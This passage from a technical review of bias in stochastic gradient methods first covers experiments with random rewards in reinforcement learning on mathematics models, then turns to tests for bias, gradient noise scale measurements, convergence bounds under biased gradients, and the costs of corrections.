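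Other researchers doubted the size of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had underestimated how well their models performed before training. A better prompt, such as one with a few worked examples, can raise a model's score without further training. In a summary of *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research estimated that the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 5 points when the starting score is corrected. If that is right, most of the improvement came from answering in the format that the test required.

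The model may also have seen the test questions during training. According to a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*, a check for memorised MATH-500 questions gave 54.6% for the Qwen model and 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* therefore generated new arithmetic problems that could not have appeared in any training data. On these problems, only correct rewards, not random ones, produced steady improvement.

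Random rewards are also easy to confuse with wrong labels, which do carry information. *Spurious Rewards* had also reported large gains from training on incorrect answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those answers and found that at least 16% were correct. Training without these gave a MATH-500 score 9% below that from clean data and no better than that from rewarding any answer in the right format. Using random numbers as the answer key pushed the model below its starting accuracy. This does not contradict the coin-flip result, because a random answer key rewards almost no answers, while a coin flip rewards half of them.

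### Clipping and contamination put to the test

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues tested both the clipping and contamination explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards on the DeepScaleR set of mathematics problems, using 16 answers per problem, a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 and no KL penalty. They repeated the training several times with clipping and several times without.

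Clipping does not appear to have caused the gains, since accuracy often improved without it and sometimes declined when it was used. Clipping also affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. It did change entropy, which fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The two-answer calculation predicts this rise for a policy that already picks most tokens with near certainty, whereas the genetic analogy would lead one to expect a fall.

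Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages zero but the correction may not. A steady bias 1/17 the size of the noise would overtake the accumulated noise after about 290 (17²) steps.

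Contamination did not predict which models improved either. Without clipping, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the test questions too, showed no comparable gain. But the Llama model's gain does not rule out contamination, because the models it was built from also showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

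Their explanation is that stronger models lose less from random rewards. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, correct rewards would give those answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G before normalisation. Coin-flip rewards reduce this total to zero on average, and the reduction has a variance of n(G − n)/(4G). The average reduction and its variance both shrink as n approaches G, which fits the smoother training curves of stronger models. But because the correct answers are left with no advantage on average, the calculation explains why random rewards harm stronger models less without explaining why any model improves.

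Problem difficulty also mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated for 20 passes through the data and improved little, while the distilled Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training. *Mirage or Method?* likewise finds that such surprising results depend on how well the model can already do the task, measured by whether any of several attempts succeeds.

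Gupta and Joshi, writing in October 2026, still treat the cause as an open question, though the evidence narrows it down. Random rewards can change a model a great deal, and the direction of the change depends on the algorithm and on what the model already tends to do. Clipping can tilt updates towards common tokens, but it was not necessary for the gains. The gains did not appear on fresh arithmetic problems, so there is little reason to think that the Qwen model learned any new mathematics from random rewards.

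## What the cases share, and how to test for and bound the bias

The nine cases differ in where errors that average zero stop cancelling. This determines which changes reduce the bias and which test reveals it.

| Case | Where the bias enters | Effect of a smaller step size | Effect of larger batches or more samples | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided loss | Where training settles | Shrinks in proportion | Larger batches shrink it | Halve the step size |
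| Varying noise in a valley of minima | Where training settles | Slower drift, similar end point | Slower drift, similar end point | Switch to the full batch and see whether the drift stops |
| Clipping and sign updates | The update | None | Shrinks if averaging comes first | Compare small-batch and pooled updates |
| One-sided hardware and rounding errors | The gradient or the update | Usually little | Shrinks on analog chips, not for systematic rounding | Raise the precision |
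| Choosing and judging on one sample | The reported score or the step size | None | Shrinks | Judge on fresh data |
| Tuning over short horizons | The tuning objective | Not applicable | More evaluation data do not help | Solve a toy problem exactly |
| Simulated collisions | The gradient estimate | None | Disappears for a steep ramp, not for a jump | Solve a toy problem exactly |
| KL penalties and group-normalised rewards | The gradient formula | None | Remains | Solve a toy problem exactly |
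| Lucky actions | The data the policy collects | Much rarer | Rarer | Train on rewards with no information |

### Which biases vanish with the step size

If the average update at θ is −ηu(θ), training settles where u(θ) = 0, whatever the step size η. If u is not zero at the true minimum, as with clipping under skewed noise, reducing η weakens the push away from the minimum and the pull back towards it by the same factor, so training settles more slowly at the same wrong point.

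On a lopsided loss, u is zero at the minimum, and the shift comes only from the spread of the parameters, which shrinks as the step size η does. Most training schedules reduce η towards the end, which removes both the spread and the shift. Any error left in u is then the main one.

Lucky actions depend on the step size for another reason: with smaller steps, the policy samples more alternatives before its probabilities become extreme.

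### Six tests

To test an update rule for bias, one can freeze the parameters and the optimiser's running averages, compute the update from each of many small batches without applying it, and average the results. One then compares this average with the single update computed from the same examples pooled into one batch. For plain SGD the two match, apart from rounding. In the clipping example with a threshold of 2, the clipped single-example gradients at the minimum average −0.7, while the pooled gradient is close to zero.

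Computing the averaged and pooled updates from the same examples cancels most of the noise in their difference. For Adam without momentum at the minimum of that parabola, with β₂ = 0.999 and v = 9, the average update is wrong by about 0.0013 step sizes, while single updates have a standard deviation of about 1. Measuring the average directly would take over two million draws for the bias to reach two standard errors. The difference between the averaged and pooled updates has a standard deviation of about 0.004 per draw, so about 40 draws are enough.

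This comparison cannot detect an error that affects both sides equally, such as a wrong gradient formula or per-example clipping. It also misses the shift on a lopsided loss, where the update is unbiased.

Halving the step size η tests whether it biases where training settles. Both runs need to continue until their average positions stop changing, with at least twice as many steps for the smaller step size. If halving η moves the average position and the bias is proportional to η, the remaining bias is about as large as that move. If the average position does not move, it may still be wrong, because clipping bias does not depend on η. Doubling the batch size instead will reveal clipping bias if the program averages gradients before clipping them. With neural networks, the two runs may also end near different minima.

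Scoring the final choice on fresh data reveals the optimiser's curse, provided the data are set aside before any choices are made and used only for that score. If the score leads to another round of changes, the data are no longer fresh. Fresh data cannot reveal a wrong objective, because a step size that looks best over ten steps will also look best over ten steps on new examples.

In reinforcement learning, one way to test for bias is to train on a reward that carries no information, such as a coin flip or the same reward for every answer. A change points to a bias only if it recurs across many random seeds, because unbiased noise also moves the parameters in any one run. This test misses biases that depend on real differences between prompts, such as the extra weight GRPO gives to hard prompts.

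To test for rounding errors, one can replay the same batches in the same order with one operation at a time in higher precision. The gradients from a single step or the share of runs that fail can show the effect of rounding, but the final weights can't, because even harmless rounding differences eventually lead two runs to different weights. Higher precision does not correct errors in the formula.

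The most sensitive test enumerates every outcome instead of sampling. It reduces the problem to two or three possible outcomes, runs the real training code on each, weights the updates by the outcomes' probabilities, and compares the total with the derivative of the exact objective. Two outputs were enough to show that k3, used as a loss, has a gradient of 0.30 instead of the correct 0.22. A toy problem can show that a bias exists and why, but not how large it is in a real model.

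### How many samples a test needs

If single estimates have standard deviation s, the average of n independent estimates has a standard error of s/√n. A bias b equals two standard errors when

n = (2s/b)².

A bias of 1% of the noise equals two standard errors at 200², or 40,000, samples. With that many samples, a test that requires a result of two standard errors has only about an even chance of detecting the bias, because the measured value is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. An 80% chance takes about 80,000 samples. Comparing two procedures on independent data doubles the number of samples needed for each.

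If the bias doesn't depend on batch size, the test works equally well with 400 batches of 100 examples or 40,000 single examples. If it does, as when gradients are clipped after averaging, the test must use the batch size of the real run.

A model has many parameters, so some will show large differences by chance. To avoid the optimiser's curse, one can choose a direction with half the samples and measure the bias along it with the other half.

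Published noise measurements usually use far fewer batches. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) estimated a gradient of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B from changes in its loss, using 200 independent batches at each of eight batch sizes. These were enough to show that the noise fell to the size of the typical gradient at a batch size between 128 and 256. But with 200 batches, two standard errors of the mean are 14% of the noise in a single batch, so a bias of 1% of that noise would have been too small to detect.

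### Separating signal from noise with two batch sizes

The overall level of noise is much easier to measure than a small bias. The same measurements at two batch sizes that give the signal, |g|², also give the noise:

tr(Σ) ≈ (|ĝ_small|² − |ĝ_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big).

Suppose the squared length of the gradient estimate averages 32.25 with batches of 32 and 4.91 with batches of 256. Then |g|² is 1 and tr(Σ) is 1,000, so the gradient noise scale, tr(Σ)/|g|², is 1,000 examples. Because |g|² is estimated from a small difference between two large numbers, a measurement at 256 that is 5% too high makes the estimate 28% too high.

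These measurements take almost no extra computation in large training runs. When several processors share a batch, each computes a gradient from its own part before the program averages them. The gradient on one processor serves as the small-batch gradient and the average as the big-batch gradient. McCandlish and colleagues keep separate moving averages of the signal and the noise and divide only at the end, which limits the bias of the ratio. Aach and colleagues measured 433 training runs in this way, with four or eight processors each.

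The noise scale also depends on the training settings. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of step size to batch size by a factor of 16 partway through training, the noise scale rose by the same factor. Smaller steps bring the parameters closer to a minimum, where the gradient is smaller but the noise is not. Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale was nearly the same across well-tuned runs, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. It also matched across models of different sizes at the same training loss, so the noise scale of a large model can be estimated from a small one.

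Engineers use the noise scale to predict the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring little benefit, but the prediction is rough. Aach and colleagues found the prediction too high for image classification and too low for generating text and images. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* found it too low by several orders of magnitude for two language models. Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of the critical batch size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* measured the critical batch size directly by starting several branches from one checkpoint, training each with a different batch size for 2 billion tokens, and choosing the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the others.

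A simpler check is to plot gradient length against batch size B. If noise dominates, the length falls as 1/√B, which is a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO and measured a slope of −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 prompts per batch. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the length by 0.823, compared with the 0.707 expected from pure noise.

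That last figure implies a noise scale of roughly 3,700 prompts, which predicts a slope of about −0.46 for the smaller batches, close to the measured slope. Learning curves plotted against the number of answers used also stayed together for batches of up to 1,024 prompts and separated at 2,048 and 4,096.

The usual noise scale assumes plain SGD. For sign updates, Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, use

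(sum of the coordinates' standard deviations)² / (sum of the gradient's absolute values)².

If the batch is R times this noise scale, the average sign update keeps at least 1 − 1/√R of its noise-free progress, which is at least half when R = 4. On a 160-million-parameter language model, adjusting the batch size during training to follow this noise scale and a similar one for Muon matched the validation loss of constant small batches with up to 66% fewer steps.

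None of these measurements can detect a constant bias. If every gradient estimate contains the same error, that error is part of the average at both batch sizes, so the formulas count it as signal.

### A bound on the remaining error

Suppose the gradient estimate averages g + b, where g is the true gradient and b is the bias. Let the gradient change at a rate of at most L, and let the step size be at most 1/L. Without noise, one step then lowers the loss by at least

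½η(|g|² − |b|²).

The loss therefore keeps falling as long as the bias is shorter than the gradient. Now suppose that

|b|² ≤ A₁|g|² + A₂, with A₁ below 1.

A₁ limits the relative bias, which shrinks with the gradient, and A₂ the absolute bias, which does not. Progress is guaranteed until |g|² falls to A₂/(1 − A₁). *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* adds noise of variance σ² and proves that the squared gradient, averaged over T steps, is at most

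2F/(ηT(1 − A₁)) + ηLσ²/(1 − A₁) + A₂/(1 − A₁),

where F is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Longer training reduces the first term and smaller steps reduce the second. Neither affects the third.

The parabola x²/2, whose gradient is x, shows the difference between the two kinds of bias. The table gives the optimiser's position when it starts at x = 1, with a step size of 0.1 and no noise.

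| Steps | Exact gradient, x | Relative bias, 0.5x | Absolute bias, x + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.599 | 0.284 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.077 | −0.094 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.100 |

With relative bias, the estimate is zero only where the true gradient is zero, so training is slower but reaches the minimum. With absolute bias, training passes the true minimum after about 23 steps and stops at x = −0.1, where the estimate is zero. The square of the true gradient there is 0.01, which equals the bound A₂/(1 − A₁) with A₁ = 0 and A₂ = 0.01.

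The loss can be large even where the gradient is small. If the squared gradient is always at least 2μ times the excess loss, the bias adds at most A₂/(2μ(1 − A₁)) to the loss, which is 0.005 in this example. Without such a condition, the bias may increase the loss without limit. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* gives an example where the loss equals |x| when |x| is above 1. If the gradient estimate is always 2 too low, then for x above 1 the estimate is −1 while the true gradient is +1, so x moves away from the minimum forever.

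Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *On the Limits of Biased Derivative Information for Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, prove a lower limit on the number of gradient estimates that a broad class of gradient-based methods needs. This limit matches the general bound, so a better algorithm in that class can improve on the bound by at most a constant factor. When noise dominates, reaching the floor set by a bias b takes a number of estimates proportional to 1/b⁴. Reducing the bias tenfold lowers the floor, but reaching the new floor can therefore take 10,000 times as many estimates.

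The condition on A₁ excludes some harmless cases. If the estimate is always twice the true gradient, the bias is as long as the gradient, so A₁ is 1, but the only effect is to double the step size. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) uses a more general condition that instead requires the average estimate to have a large enough component along the true gradient. Its bound also includes a constant error term that smaller steps cannot remove.

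### Adaptive methods

*Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to Adagrad and RMSProp, which, like Adam, divide by the root of past squared gradients. After n steps, its bound on the squared gradient is of order log n/√n plus a term for the bias. A constant bias again keeps the bound above zero however large n is, while a bias that shrinks fast enough does not change the rate.

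In their test on a ten-dimensional quadratic, a bias that shrank as n^(−1/4), where n is the step number, did no visible harm. When a gradient estimate's bias is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of random samples per estimate, N = n^(1/4) would be enough on this problem, which is only 10 samples at step 10,000.

These theorems require the divisor to depend only on earlier gradients, so they don't cover standard RMSProp and Adam, where the divisor is correlated with the current gradient. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) identifies this correlation as the reason both methods can fail to converge even on convex problems. The bound of Dereich and colleagues covers this correlation, but only for strongly convex losses.

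### How loose the bounds are

The bounds use only the length of the bias and assume the worst direction. On a quadratic, a bias of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.005 to the loss. If another direction has curvature 0.01, then μ is 0.01 and the bound is 0.5, a hundred times the actual increase. The bound would be exact only if the bias lay entirely along the flatter direction.

Theoretical convergence rates can be just as pessimistic. Top-k compression keeps only the largest coordinates of each gradient. If it keeps 1% of them, A₁ can be as high as 0.99, and the theory allows training to be 100 times slower. In *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 took longer than without compression, but reached about the same training error within the same 180 passes through the data. Keeping a random 1% instead slowed training far more.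 The worst case for top-k requires all coordinates to be equally large, but in a real network a few large coordinates can carry much of the gradient.

Cortild, Ketels and colleagues (2026) report in *Bias-Optimal Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the best possible bound is unknown even for unbiased SGD on smooth convex losses. They also point out that a strongly convex loss can never satisfy the common assumption of a fixed limit on gradient size. Surendran and colleagues need that assumption for their best rates. The bounds are therefore more useful for identifying which errors will remain than for predicting their size.

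### What a correction costs

Removing a bias usually adds variance, computation or both.

| Correction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating from two step sizes | Two runs, with five times the variance if they use independent data |
| Importance weights for whole responses | A mean-square weight of about 8,100 for 10,000 tokens with a typical mismatch of 0.03 per token |
| Crediting an answer with its effect on the group's rewards | 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance |
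| Dividing each analog weight between two devices | An upper bound on the error with an extra factor of 256 when the largest response is four times the smallest |
| Scoring the final choice on fresh data | Data that nobody can use for training or selection |

An optimiser that estimates gradients from function values alone converges more slowly than one with unbiased gradient estimates. Bhavsar and Prashanth (2020), in *Non-asymptotic bounds for stochastic optimization with biased noisy gradient oracles*, study methods that perturb the parameters by a distance r. The bias is proportional to r² and the variance to 1/r², so a perturbation ten times smaller cuts the bias a hundredfold and raises the variance a hundredfold. With the best trade-off between bias and variance, reaching a squared gradient of ε takes about 1/ε³ steps, compared with 1/ε² for unbiased estimates. For ε = 0.01, ignoring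 constants, that is a million steps instead of 10,000.

A short calculation shows when a correction is worthwhile. Suppose it removes a bias b but multiplies the variance s² of each estimate by k. After averaging n estimates, the mean squared error is b² + s²/n without the correction and ks²/n with it. The biased estimate is better as long as

n < (k − 1)(s/b)².

For b = 0.01s and k = 5, the limit is 40,000 samples, which is also the number at which the bias equals two standard errors. A correction that multiplies the variance by less than five therefore becomes worthwhile with fewer samples than a direct measurement would need to detect the bias.

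With a constant step size η, SGD in effect averages about n = 2/(ηh) gradient estimates in a direction of curvature h. If ηh = 0.001, n is 2,000, and removing a bias equal to 1% of the noise's standard deviation is worthwhile only if it raises the variance by less than 20%. Correcting bias matters more in flat directions and late in training, when the step size is small.

The choice between a critic and a group baseline follows the same logic. In terms of the alignment c and noise scale ν used by Wei and colleagues, the estimator with the larger c²/ν gives the better direction when batches are small. If that is the critic, the group baseline overtakes it at a batch size of

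(c_critic² ν_group − c_group² ν_critic) / (c_group² − c_critic²).

This crossover can occur at a batch size too large to be practical. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions per run, two of the three critic-based versions still earned more reward than the group baseline at a batch size of 65,536.

If the bias shrinks with more samples, training can begin with biased estimates from few samples and use more samples later. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (2018) proves that SGD with such estimates can match the usual convergence rates with high probability, provided each estimate uses enough samples to keep its relative error small.
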